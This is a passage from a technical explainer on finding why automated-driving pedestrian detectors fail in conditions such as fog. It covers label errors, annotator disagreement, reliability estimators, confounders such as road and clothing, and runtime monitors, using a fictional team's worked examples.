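Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, use this idea to define a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero. The same foggy street can therefore be a corner case for one detector but not for another trained on different data. Engineers usually define corner cases by giving examples of rare and difficult situations instead. One earlier taxonomy lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some cars already on sale drive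 themselves only in traffic jams.

They distinguish unfamiliar objects, which change part of an image, from changes such as fog, which affect all of it. To detect fog, they average the features over the image into one list of numbers, then measure its distance from the lists for the training images. One version uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. If the training data contain only 30 foggy images, the 50th-nearest neighbour of a new foggy image must be a clear one, which is probably far away. With 500 varied foggy images, the 50th-nearest neighbour is probably foggy too and much closer. Sixty frames from a single foggy approach could also reduce the distance, even though they show only one scene, so the team should keep only one frame per scene for this check.

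To test the method, Schmidt and colleagues used Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather, as the training data and added synthetic fog to Cityscapes images at three densities. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen foggy image is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 50%. A version that fits a mixture of bell curves to the features reached 68% in the lightest fog, 87% in the middle density and 98.5% in the densest. For one of their two networks that label every pixel, the average overlap with the true regions was 75.8 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the densest.

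They conclude that light fog is hard to detect because it hardly differs from the training data, and that it does little harm. That is plausible, but they tested only three fog densities and averaged the results over whole images, in which a distant pedestrian takes up very few pixels. A detector could miss the pedestrian in light fog and the average would barely change.

The method also picks up differences that may not matter. It scored 99.9% on A2D2, another driving dataset, which Schmidt and colleagues include as an example of a change of setting rather than bad weather. It scored as high on ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night. A new camera or city may therefore stand out as much as a snowstorm, and the ACDC score may partly reflect that dataset's different cameras and streets.

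### A density monitor with borrowed features

The features can also come from models other than the detector under test. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) takes them from four large, general-purpose image models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) and combines them with five ways of measuring how typical an image is of the Cityscapes training set. The monitor is trained without examples of fog or unusual objects and needs no access to the perception model.

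For each combination, they set the alarm threshold so that 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images passed, then counted the misses, which are unusual images that also passed. The table gives the misses for two of the image models, each combined with a normalizing flow, a network that learns to calculate the density of the features.

| Unusual images | Missed with Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | Missed with DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
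|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 83% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 54% |
| Real fog | 8% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 28% |
| Obstacles on the road | 16% | 46% |

The choice of features evidently matters a lot, and a team can't know in advance which features will work for its own conditions. Picking the best of many combinations after seeing the results also makes the method look more effective than it would be on a new problem.

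Keser and colleagues then checked whether unusual images are also difficult ones. They tested Cityscapes-trained networks on images from Indian roads and kept only the quarter of the images most similar to the training data. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%, and two others improved by four to five percentage points. Similarity to the training data is therefore somewhat related to difficulty, but a gain of about six points is modest when three-quarters of the images have been discarded.

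The fictional team uses density mainly to choose which images to look at. Someone can go through the 200 most isolated images, notice that many show fog, and add a column for fog. The team should also score recordings from outside the dataset. If the training data contain no fog at all, scoring the training images can't reveal that gap, and fog will stand out only when the team scores a foggy image from another source.

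### Missing and inaccurate labels

All these checks assume that the labels are correct. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues tested that assumption on KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. They had several people search the images for pedestrians, then asked at least 11 people about each one. In 1,497 images with 896 labelled pedestrians, they found 384 label errors. The original annotators had missed 228 pedestrians and drawn inaccurate boxes around another 156.

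These figures depend on what the labels were supposed to include. The original labels miss 42 pedestrians if only people at least 40 pixels tall count and the new annotators have to be fairly sure of each one. They miss 683 if everyone counts, including people in regions that KITTI's annotators marked as not worth labelling. A minimum height in pixels also limits how far away a labelled person can be. If a pedestrian 40 metres away is 30 pixels tall in the fictional team's images, a 40-pixel minimum leaves everyone beyond 30 metres unlabelled.

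*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more classes and three more datasets. Its new labels increased the number of labeled objects by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. Missing boxes were the most common error in every dataset, and wrong classes were rare. One detector trained on KITTI had an average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) of 78.5 on the original labels and 27.3 on the new ones. It had presumably learned to ignore many of the objects the original annotators left unlabeled.

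Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is, especially in fog, where annotators and detectors may miss the same faint figures. Suppose 100 pedestrians stand in fog and the annotators label 80 of them. The detector finds 72 of these and four of the other 20. Its measured miss rate is 10%, but its true miss rate is 24%. The four unlabelled pedestrians it found also count as false detections.

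That last effect offers a way to find label errors. Penquitt and colleagues ranked an existing detector's apparent false detections on KITTI by confidence and chose the best cut-off. 57% of the detections above it were real label errors, and these made up 62% of all the label errors. On Cityscapes the figures were 28% and 44%. The ranking did better than three methods that were more elaborate. It cannot find a pedestrian whom both the annotators and the detector missed, so someone should also search a random sample of foggy images by eye.

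### When annotators disagree

Asking several people about the same object shows where labels are uncertain. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, turn the answers to a question such as "is this a human being?" into a score from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha = 1-\left(1-\frac{n_?}{n}\right)\cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n-n_?}-\frac12\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of annotators and $n_?$ the number who can't tell. If everyone says yes, the score is 0. If six of 11 say yes, three say no and two can't tell, it is 0.73. If nobody can tell, the score is 1 by definition.

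A high score can have several causes. Sometimes an annotator makes a mistake. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes two neighbouring figures in one image. Four of five annotators called one a pedestrian and the other a bicycle, and the fifth gave the opposite answers, apparently by confusing the two. In other cases, the image is too blurred or the person too well hidden for anyone to tell which label is right. The image can also be clear when the definition doesn't specify which label applies.

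The team can often separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If annotators agree after watching the whole video, the single image lacked the information. If they agree after reading a clearer definition, the gap was in the specification. Adding annotators would help with occasional mistakes, but if the definition is undecided, it would only give a more precise measure of the disagreement.

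Contradictory labels also put a lower limit on the error, just as a missing input does. Suppose the dataset has 100 nearly identical images of cyclists waiting at a traffic light with one foot down, and annotators have labelled 60 of them as pedestrians and 40 as riders. A model that gives the same answer for all of them disagrees with at least 40 labels. The team can look for such groups by searching the feature space for close neighbours with different labels.

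### Is a person on a scooter a pedestrian?

Schwirten and colleagues describe a common rule for people on bicycles and scooters, under which anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian and anyone else on the vehicle is a rider. The rule settles the case of the waiting cyclist, but fails if a parked car hides her feet. Someone riding a kick scooter puts a foot down every second or so, and would change class each time. Such changes can be dangerous, as in Tempe, where the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

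The right definition depends on what the car does with the label. If it brakes the same way for pedestrians and riders, confusing the two does little harm to emergency braking, and the team could merge them into one class. If it predicts their speeds differently, the distinction matters, and the specification has to define what the detector should report when the feet aren't visible.

Annotation guidelines can be too long or too vague. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one practitioner complains about 140-page guidelines, while another says their guidelines never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. Schwirten and colleagues recommend simple rules for the most important borderline cases, since annotators can't remember a rule for everything. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*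 (2021) says experts should look for ambiguities and record in the annotation procedure how to handle them.

Another option is to ask simpler questions. Penquitt and colleagues replaced "is it a pedestrian?" with two questions, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. This reduced the average width of the 95% confidence interval for the answer from 0.41 to 0.29. It also doubled the number of answers per object, which would narrow the interval anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording helped. If the team later decides that riders count as pedestrians, it can also recalculate the labels from the separate answers without asking anyone again.

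Removing ambiguous cases can change the specification without anyone noticing. Schwirten and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector with and without the examples whose ambiguity score was 0.65 or higher. They used another model to predict the annotators' answers instead of collecting them. Without these examples, the detector produced fewer false detections but found slightly fewer pedestrians, and it did worse on heavily occluded ones by the benchmark's main measure. Many of the removed examples were occluded people, so the smaller training set set weaker requirements for detecting them.

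### Conditions that nobody recorded

If the images show a condition that the team didn't record, the team can label it later. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) added 20,115 age labels to existing driving images, which made it possible to compare how often detectors missed children and adults. Across eight pedestrian detectors, the proportion of undetected children was 20.14% higher than that of adults.

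Checklists can suggest what else to label. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* uses CV-HAZOP, a checklist with more than 1,000 entries for things that might disturb a computer vision system, to find gaps in datasets. The team can often start by labelling only a sample. If it finds no lorry spray in 300 randomly chosen scenes, the same 3/*n* bound implies that spray occurs in less than about 1% of the scenes in the dataset.

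But somebody has to think of spray before the team can check the data for it. All 240 cells could each hold 300 independent scenes with no disputed labels, even if every image came from a dry road or a freshly cleaned camera. A density monitor might flag the first spray-covered image from the road if the spray changes the features enough. Otherwise, the team may learn of the condition only by looking for what the detector's failures have in common.

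## Tracing a low-confidence region to the input, the data or the model

The reliability estimator groups cases by their recorded conditions, so a search for what the detector's failures have in common can start there. In some groups, the detector misses nearly every pedestrian, and the estimator correctly predicts this. In other groups, the detector finds some pedestrians and misses others under the same recorded conditions, and the estimator can't predict which. These mixed groups suggest that the recorded conditions leave out something that affects detection. Kurzidem and colleagues based their 2023 study on the difference between these two kinds of group.

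### Uniform groups

They reused the random forest from their 2022 study, which forecasts a detector's confidence score. It had four condition variables: the object's distance, its area, its occlusion and "noise variance", a single number for every disturbance from the environment. The trees could split a group only if it had more than ten rows and the split reduced the variance of the scores by at least 0.001. For a group of *n* rows with variance *V*, the reduction is

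$$\Delta = V-\frac{n_L}{n}V_L-\frac{n_R}{n}V_R$$

where *L* and *R* stand for the two parts.

Most of the final groups were uniform and had reached the minimum size. These groups are not very informative, because the size limit may be the only reason the tree stopped splitting them. The tree could have split a larger group further. There was nothing left to separate if the scores in that group are all alike, but if they differ widely, none of the four variables seems able to separate them.

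A large uniform group is a candidate equivalence class, the term ISO/TR 4804 (a technical report on the safety of automated driving) uses for a set of inputs that lead to the same behaviour. One test can represent the whole set. Each tree learns from only a sample of the rows, so Kurzidem and colleagues checked each candidate's limits against the complete dataset, and some did not hold. One that did hold contained objects with an area below 3.6233 square metres at a noise level of at least 74%. None of these scored above 0.1 at any distance or occlusion, so in effect the detector found none of them. In a simulated scene at that noise level, it found an object of 3.753 square metres but missed the smaller ones. In other scenes it also missed objects outside these limits.

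Nearly all the uniform groups marked technical limits of this kind, which a team can use directly, for example to restrict the ODD. This limit would be severe for a pedestrian detector, because a standing adult fits into a box of one or two square metres. If the limit applies to people, the detector finds nobody at that noise level.

One test is enough if the team excludes these conditions from the ODD, because an occasional success in them does no harm. It is far too few to support a claim that the detector always succeeds in some group. The groups behind this class had about 15 rows each, and even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of 18%.

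### How the 2023 study arrived at fog

Kurzidem and colleagues chose to trace a mixed group of objects between 18.85 and 31.25 metres away, with an area of at least 2.018 square metres, at noise levels from 62% to 78%. Similar groups appeared in several trees. The cause could be the estimator, its data or its inputs, and they tried to rule out each in turn.

To test the estimator, Kurzidem and colleagues trained a boosted model and another that predicts several targets at once. All three models still made large errors on some cases, and they concluded that none was significantly better than the others. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the forest's mean squared error was 0.0225 and the largest improvement was 0.0122, more than half of the forest's error. Some of that improvement may reflect an easier test, because the model with several targets could not use cases in which the detector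 had missed the object. The errors also cover the whole test set, and comparing the three models on only the rows in the mixed group would have been more relevant.

To check the data, they plotted the rows in the group. High and low scores lay side by side at around 21 metres, and occlusion did not separate them. They judged the dataset balanced enough, although area and occlusion were slightly unbalanced. They did not add any rows, arguing that a group above the minimum size already had enough rows to split, so more would probably leave it mixed.

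A tree can also stop splitting for another reason, which weakens that argument. The forest came from the software library scikit-learn, which multiplies a split's reduction in variance by the group's share of all the rows before comparing it with the minimum threshold. With 10,000 rows and a threshold of 0.001, splitting a group of 30 rows would require a reduction of 0.33, but the variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. The tree would therefore leave the group mixed even if a recorded variable separated it perfectly.

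Kurzidem and colleagues give the formula without this weighting and don't state how many rows they had. Without the weighting, small mixed groups should be rare. If half of 30 rows score 0.1 and half score 0.9, even a random split reduces the variance by about 0.005 on average, well over the threshold. Only a mixed group whose rows have identical recorded conditions would stay unsplit. A team can avoid the problem by refitting a tree to the mixed group's rows alone, with no minimum reduction, and checking it on other rows.

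After ruling out the estimator and the data, they examined the inputs. The plot also showed an almost straight line of low scores at 23 metres, across nearly all noise levels. They looked up the frames behind this line, and every one had a fog density above zero in CARLA's weather settings. Noise variance had combined fog, rain and white noise into one measure. Fog and rain look similar in CARLA, but fog also limits how far the camera can see, and the estimator could not distinguish between them.

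Fog density also met the two conditions they had set for every variable in the table: it is relevant to safety, and a sensor independent of the detector can measure it. Fog density correlated strongly with noise variance and hardly at all with the other three variables. When they gave fog its own column and refitted the estimator, the trees split the old mixed group into more uniform ones. They call these experiments preliminary and report no error for the refitted estimator.

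Two further checks would strengthen the evidence that fog caused the low scores. Every low-scoring frame on the line had fog, but that is weak evidence if most of the high-scoring frames nearby had fog too, and Kurzidem and colleagues don't report how many did. They also don't report a run in which they changed only the fog density.

### Was fog an unknown unknown?

The paper describes fog as an unknown unknown for the estimator. The detector received the fog in its images all along, and the information the estimator lacked was in a log file. The researchers also knew about the fog, since it was a setting in their simulator and they had deliberately merged it with other disturbances.

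In the fictional team's case, this would be like finding the visibility readings in a weather station's archive after the detector had already missed people. This is useful, and the mixed group did lead the researchers to the right frames. But those frames already had a field named fog_density that the researchers could read. If the cause had been a smear on the lens that no one had thought of, the frames would have had no field for it, and someone would have had to recognise it in the images.

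The study is therefore stronger evidence that mixed groups show where to look than that the method can find conditions nobody has thought of. Kurzidem and colleagues mention other limits. They resolved only one mixed group, whereas an estimator usually has many. Their estimator had only four inputs, which made the search easier, and it predicted only confidence scores, so a condition that affects something else, such as the position of the box, could go undetected. Adding a variable can also change earlier results. Separating fog from noise variance changed the meaning of "74% noise", so they would have to re-evaluate the equivalence class as well.

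### Changing the estimator

The fictional team can follow the same order with stricter tests. One of its groups contains 400 cases, each a single frame from a separate approach. All show an unoccluded pedestrian about 40 metres ahead in daylight. The detector detected the pedestrian in 314 of them (78.5%), so the estimator forecasts 0.785 and has a Brier score of 0.169.

A group like this deserves attention first if its failures could hurt someone. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* separates hazardous misperceptions from the rest for this reason, and a pedestrian missed at 40 metres is a clear candidate for the hazardous category. The team should then check the labels of the 86 misses. If annotators drew some of the boxes around signposts, those misses are labelling errors.

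Next the team fits other types of estimator and larger ones, and scores them on approaches that none of them has learned from:

| Estimator | Brier score, training cases | Brier score, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| Forest of 500 trees | 0.094 | 0.172 |
| Boosted trees | 0.121 | 0.171 |
| Neural network | 0.148 | 0.170 |

The forest scores 0.094 only because it has memorised individual training cases, down to which approach was 39.7 metres away and which was 40.2. No estimator scores below 0.169 on new cases.

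The set of estimators should include some that don't build trees one split at a time, because a tree built that way can miss a cause that is in the table. For example, low sun dazzles a camera that faces east in the morning or west in the evening. In a group with equal numbers of all four combinations of heading and time of day, the detector might find 10% of pedestrians when it faces the sun and 90% when the sun is behind it. Splitting by either heading or time of day gives 50% on both sides. Neither split reduces the variance, so the tree stops, although using both columns together would cut the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. A neural network could find the pattern, and so could a tree that has to keep splitting even when a split doesn't reduce the variance.

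The team can also estimate the error floor without fitting a model. It pairs each case with the case whose recorded conditions are most similar, then counts the pairs with opposite outcomes. If both cases in a pair have the same success rate, the chance of opposite outcomes is twice the variance of the outcome (the Gini index), so half the share of such pairs estimates the floor. If 68 of 200 pairs (34%) have opposite outcomes, the estimated floor is 0.17. The estimators in the table already score close to that, so a better one could gain little from these columns.

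### Adding rows

If the estimator has simply seen too few cases, its error should fall as the team adds more. A learning curve plots the error on new cases against the number of training cases. For an estimator that forecasts the success rate it has observed, the expected Brier score after *n* cases is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

so the curve falls towards the error floor and then flattens. The table compares the team's present estimator with one that also knows about fog, which the team has yet to discover.

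| Training cases in the group | Expected score without fog | Expected score with fog |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| 200 | 0.170 | 0.107 |
| 800 | 0.169 | 0.106 |
| 3,200 | 0.169 | 0.105 |

Going from 50 to 3,200 cases gains 0.003, about a twentieth of what a fog column gains.

A flat curve has other possible explanations. If the new rows come from the same few weeks as the old ones, they may add no information, so some should come from other seasons and roads. The curve of a very simple estimator also flattens early, because it can't use the extra rows. The team should also draw the curve for its most flexible estimator. If that estimator does much better on its training cases than on new ones, and its curve is still falling, more rows may help.

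### Comparing cases that should have turned out alike

When neither a better estimator nor more rows help, the team compares cases that have the same recorded conditions but opposite outcomes. Explanations of the estimator's forecasts can't show why these outcomes differ. Kuznietsov and colleagues, for example, interpret their random forest with Shapley values, which assign each recorded condition a share of the difference between one forecast and the average forecast. Two cases with identical records get identical Shapley values, even if the detector found the pedestrian in one case and missed the pedestrian in the other. The cause of the different outcomes must be something the table doesn't record.

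The team shuffles the images of missed and detected pedestrians and asks someone who doesn't know the outcomes to describe them. A reviewer who knew the outcomes and suspected fog would notice faint mist in the failures but overlook it in the successes. The team also collects any data the car logged that nobody put in the table, such as location, camera temperature, wiper setting and software version.

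In this batch, 72 of the 86 pedestrians the detector missed (84%) were in fog, compared with 48 of the 314 it found (15%). If fog had been equally common in both groups, it would not explain the misses.

### Measuring the candidate and confirming it

Fog is still only a candidate. The team writes down what counts as fog, has someone label all 400 cases by that definition without seeing the outcomes, and refits the estimator:

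| Condition | Cases | Found | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 280 | 266 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Fog | 120 | 48 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| All | 400 | 314 | – | 0.105 |

The score falls from 0.169 to 0.105. But the team chose fog because it fitted these cases, so they also need to test the new forecasts on new cases. They fix both sets of forecasts in advance and record another 200 approaches on different days. The detector finds 132 of 140 pedestrians in clear air and 26 of 60 in fog. On this batch, the old forecast of 0.785 scores 0.166 and the new forecasts score 0.112, so most of the improvement remains.

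In new recordings, something else may have changed along with the fog. In a simulator, the team can run the same 100 scenes twice and change only the fog. If the detector finds 94 pedestrians without fog and 45 with it (50 lost and one gained), the simulated fog is almost certainly the cause. The recordings complement this test because their fog is real.

### Automated searches for what failures share

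A person can look through 86 images in an afternoon, but a fleet of test cars can produce 86,000 failures. Slice discovery automates the first review. A slice is a set of images with something in common, and the aim is to find slices on which the model does unusually badly, without knowing in advance what the images in them have in common.

A typical method takes features from a general-purpose image model and groups images that have similar features and similar errors. It is better to group by the estimator's error than by the detector's. Distant pedestrians are hard to find, so grouping by misses alone will mostly produce clusters of distant pedestrians, and the table already records distance. The estimator's error is the outcome (1 for a found pedestrian, 0 for a miss) minus the forecast. In the group of 400, the foggy images average 0.40 − 0.785 = −0.385 and the clear ones average +0.165.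 In a cluster with a strongly negative average, the detector missed pedestrians more often than the estimator predicted from the recorded conditions.

The next step is to name the cluster. Some image models place pictures and phrases in the same feature space, so a program can look for the phrase closest to the cluster, such as "a street in fog". Alternatively, a vision-language model can write a caption for every image. A program then looks for words more common in the captions of failures, or a language model compares those captions with the others and proposes differences. The proposals are easy for an engineer to understand and may include conditions missing from her own list.

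A captioning model tends to mention what people usually mention in pictures, such as a red bus, and may leave out a faint smear on the lens. It may call the same weather "misty", "hazy" and "overcast", so that no single word stands out. It can also describe things that aren't there. Even moderate errors make a cause look weaker. If the captions indicate fog only as reliably as the fog-lamp switch did, a column made from them gives about half the improvement that a column recording the fog itself would.

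A safer method is to use the captions to suggest possible causes, and then have the software answer a direct question about every image, such as whether fog hides the far end of the road. People should answer the same question for a random sample to measure how often the software is wrong. They should take extra care with images in that sample where the pedestrian is barely visible, because fog that makes the detector fail may also make the captioning model fail.

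### Candidates that succeed by chance

An automated search can propose dozens of conditions, and some will seem to matter by chance. If the team tests 50 irrelevant conditions at the usual 5% level, it can expect 2.5 false hits. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Even columns filled by tossing a coin slightly lower the Brier score on the cases used to choose them. The best of 50 such columns would typically lower the score on the 400 cases by between 0.002 and 0.003.

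One precaution is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of candidates, here 50, and accept only results that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Fog passes this test easily, because a gap between 95% and 40% in 400 cases is far too large to be luck. A rare cause may not pass. If eight of the images show a smeared lens and the detector missed the pedestrian in five of them, the chance of so many misses at the usual rate is just over 1%. That would be notable for a single candidate but is unremarkable among 50. The sensible response is to collect more cases with deliberately smeared lenses.

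A slice discovery program compares a vast number of possible groupings before it reports one, so the number of candidates is unknown and no correction of the 5% significance level is reliable. Only images that the search did not use can confirm the result. These can be new images or half of the existing ones, provided that all images recorded on the same day are in the same half. The team searches one half, writes down its few best candidates and tests only those on the other.

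### Candidates that stand in for the cause

A candidate can pass every statistical test and still not be the cause. Of the 400 cases, 150 come from the road along the river, where the detector found only 83 pedestrians (55%). On the other roads, it found 231 of 250 (92%). Someone who had never thought about fog might conclude that the detector has a problem with that road, perhaps because of its trees. Splitting by road and weather together gives a different picture:

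| | River road | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 40 of 42 (95%) | 226 of 238 (95%) |
| Fog | 43 of 108 (40%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Within each kind of weather, the road makes almost no difference. It looked harmful because 72% of its cases were foggy, compared with 5% elsewhere. An estimator that used the road instead of fog would do well enough on recordings from the same autumn, but it would give false alarms by the river in summer and no warning in a foggy town. Anyone relying on it could also send the camera crew to photograph the river on sunny days.

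The comparison in fog includes only 12 cases from other roads, so it would be worth recording more foggy cases on those roads. If all the fog had been on the river road and all the clear air elsewhere, no analysis of the table could have separated the effect of fog from the effect of the road, and the team would have had to drive the river road on a clear day.

Fog can itself be a proxy for another cause. Foggy mornings are often cold, and condensation on the inside of the windscreen would also blur the image. The simulated runs that change only the fog show that fog alone can lower the model's confidence, but not that it caused the whole drop on the road. Wiping the windscreen before some of the foggy drives would help to show whether condensation contributed.

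### Two causes acting together

After the split, the clear-air group is nearly uniform, but the foggy group is more mixed than the original one, with 48 found and 72 missed. The procedure can start again from there. This time the pictures differ in the pedestrians' clothing:

| | Light clothing | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 107 of 112 (96%) | 159 of 168 (95%) |
| Fog | 42 of 48 (88%) | 6 of 72 (8%) |

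Nearly all the additional misses occur when dark clothing and fog combine. Dark clothing causes none in clear air, and fog causes fairly few when the clothing is light. Removing either would prevent most of these misses, so it is not useful to single out one as the real cause. With both in the table, the Brier score falls from 0.105 to 0.060.

A team that identified only fog as the cause would have a correct but incomplete finding. If it then tested its detector in fog with testers in bright safety jackets, the detector would find 88% of them, and the team might conclude that the problem was gone. In simulation, the team can easily check such combinations by running every scene four ways, with light and dark clothing, each with and without fog.

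Searching for pairs from the start is less practical, because fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would give about 61 false hits. It is usually better to find one cause, split the data by it and look again within each part, as the team did here. That approach misses pairs in which neither condition has an effect by itself, such as heading and time of day in the low-sun example. To find those, the team needs an estimator that can combine several columns at once, or someone who understands how cameras fail.

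The search has no natural end. The remaining 0.060 may come from posture, the thickness of the fog or a bush behind the pedestrian. The team can reasonably stop once another split wouldn't change what they do next, for instance because every group is already good enough to accept or bad enough to act on.

### From the estimator back to the detector

This explains why the estimator's forecasts were poor, but not why the detector misses people in dark clothing in fog, since the detector has always had the pixels. The detector's failures may also come from the input, the data or the model, and the team has to test these separately by changing the detector.

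If the gap is in the data, training copies of the detector on increasing numbers of foggy images should reduce the misses. For example, if the miss rate in fog falls from 60% with no foggy training images to 45% with 250, 25% with 1,000 and 12% with 4,000, the gap was mainly in the data. This also seems to have been true of Bennaceur and colleagues' detector, which missed simulated children in fog before it was retrained. If the miss rate hardly changes, the team trains a larger network on the same images. An improvement would suggest that the gap is in the model.

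If neither helps, the images may not contain enough information. The team can check this by repeating its comparison of photographs with and without a pedestrian, with the pedestrian in a dark coat. The answer can change with the density of the fog. At 300 metres of visibility more examples may be enough, while at 50 metres a dark coat may not show in the image at all.

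## Choosing a remedy and showing that it worked

The right remedy depends on the cause, which can change with the density of the fog, so the fictional team may need more than one remedy.

| Finding | Remedy | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The image doesn't show the pedestrian | Add a sensor that can detect her | The new sensor has weaknesses of its own, or the car combines the two badly |
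| Misses fall as the team adds foggy images | Collect more and retrain | The images cover too few roads and days, or the detector gets worse elsewhere |
| Annotators disagree because a definition is vague | Rewrite the labelling rule and relabel | Some of the data keep the old labels |
| Only a larger network does better | Retrain a larger one | It needs more time for each frame |
| The estimator has no information about fog | Record fog and monitor it while driving | The detector misses as many people as before |
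| No better detector is ready yet | Exclude dense fog from the ODD | The car doesn't notice that it has left the ODD |
| The detector alone will never be good enough | Compensate elsewhere, for instance by driving slowly | The other safeguard fails in the same conditions |

The team can limit the car's speed in fog with a software update. Collecting foggy images may take a winter, and a new sensor may have to wait for the next version of the car. It therefore makes sense to limit the speed first and relax the limit once a better detector has passed its tests.

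### Retraining the detector

If misses fell as the team added foggy images, collecting more is the most direct remedy, because the detector then finds people it used to miss. The detector found only six of the 72 people in dark clothing in fog, so the team should concentrate on images of such people. The team also needs foggy images with nobody in them. If nearly every foggy training image contains a pedestrian, the detector may learn to report one wherever there is a grey blur, and the car will then brake when nobody is there.

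Rewriting a labelling rule costs less than photographing through a winter, but someone has to apply the new rule to the old images. If the team relabels only the training data, the detector will be tested against the old definition after learning the new one. If the team relabels the test data too, it can't compare the new scores with the old ones, so it has to score the old detector again on the new labels. The same detector can score very differently on the two sets of labels, as Penquitt and colleagues found with one trained on KITTI.

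A larger network is slower than a smaller one. At 60 km/h, an extra tenth of a second of processing means the car travels another 1.7 metres before it reacts.

### A fog sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the team installs a fog sensor and gives its readings to the reliability estimator. The sensor is right 90% of the time in both fog and clear air, and its errors are unrelated to whether the detector finds the pedestrian. Fog is present in 30% of the autumn frames, so the sensor reports fog in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of them.

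| Sensor reading | Share of all frames | Frames that really have fog | Pedestrians the detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 34% | 79% | 51.3% |
| Clear | 66% | 5% | 92.5% |

The estimator now forecasts 0.513 or 0.925, depending on the sensor's reading. Its Brier score is 0.34 × 0.513 × 0.487 + 0.66 × 0.925 × 0.075 = 0.131. The score was 0.169 without any information about fog and would be 0.105 with perfect information, so the sensor provides 60% of the improvement that perfect information would.

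The team has to fit these forecasts to the sensor's readings. If it kept the forecasts for true fog and true clear air, 0.40 and 0.95, it would recover only 52% of the gap. The recovery also depends on which frames the sensor gets wrong. Suppose the sensor is still right 90% of the time and the detector's overall success rate in fog is still 40%, but the detector misses everyone in the foggy frames that the sensor calls clear. The sensor then recovers only 45% of the gap. This could happen if the "sensor" is a program that judges fog from the same camera image and fails on the same frames as the detector.

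### Forecasting a miss does not prevent it

None of this changes the detector, which still finds only 40% of pedestrians in fog. The Brier score measures only how good the forecasts are. If the detector got worse and missed every pedestrian in fog, an estimator with perfect information about fog could forecast all those misses, and its score would improve from 0.105 to 0.033.

The forecast makes the car safer only if the car acts on it, for instance by slowing down. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so the detector has to find the pedestrian while she is more than 28 metres away. In the team's table of 1,000 rows, the detector found only 30% of pedestrians between 25 and 50 metres away in fog. From 30 km/h the car can stop in about nine metres, so it can use detections at less than 25 metres, where the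 detector found 80%.

A car that slows whenever the sensor reports fog will sometimes slow when there is none. It slows in 34% of the autumn frames, and about a fifth of those frames are clear. Where only 5% of frames have fog, two-thirds of the sensor's fog reports are false. A driver who sees a warning with every report will soon stop paying attention to the warnings.

Excluding dense fog from the ODD requires the same information, since a car can drive into fog during a journey. If the car then hands over control, the driver has to be ready, and the operator in Tempe was not, even though her job was to supervise.

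### Two recent monitors

A fog sensor covers one condition. More general runtime monitors watch for any situation in which the perception model is likely to be wrong.

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses fuzzy rules, which let a scene belong to a group to some degree. Each group has a typical example, or prototype, such as a clear day on a city street with an image contrast of 0.67. A scene's degree of membership falls with its distance *d* from the prototype:

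$$\mu=\frac{1}{1+d^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the group's spread, so a scene at distance σ has a membership of one half. Each group's rule predicts whether the perception model will be right. During training, a scene unlike any existing prototype starts a new group, and the algorithm merges or removes groups that contribute little. Training can continue when new recordings arrive or when engineers retrain the perception model.

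Engineers can use the same rules to define the operational design domain (ODD) and to raise an alarm on the road. In tests on recorded driving, a monitor that used these rules increased safety more than the other monitors did, and it did not make the system less available.

The method also adds a margin for sampling error to each group's observed error rate γ:

$$\Delta=v\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}}$$

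For 95% confidence, *v* is 1.96. A group with ten errors in 200 cases has an error rate of 5% and a margin of 3 percentage points, which gives an upper limit of 8%. But the margin is zero for any group without errors, so even ten cases without an error would appear to prove perfect reliability. A team that uses this monitor to define its ODD should calculate the limits for such groups with the exact method used earlier for cases without failures.

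The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) needs no recorded conditions. It predicts from the image whether the detector YOLOv8 has missed anyone. One part of the monitor condenses the detector's internal features into 64 numbers, and another does the same with features from the general-purpose image model DINO. The monitor then measures the angle between the two lists of numbers. It is trained to make this angle small when the detector has found everyone and large when it has missed someone, so a large angle raises an alarm.

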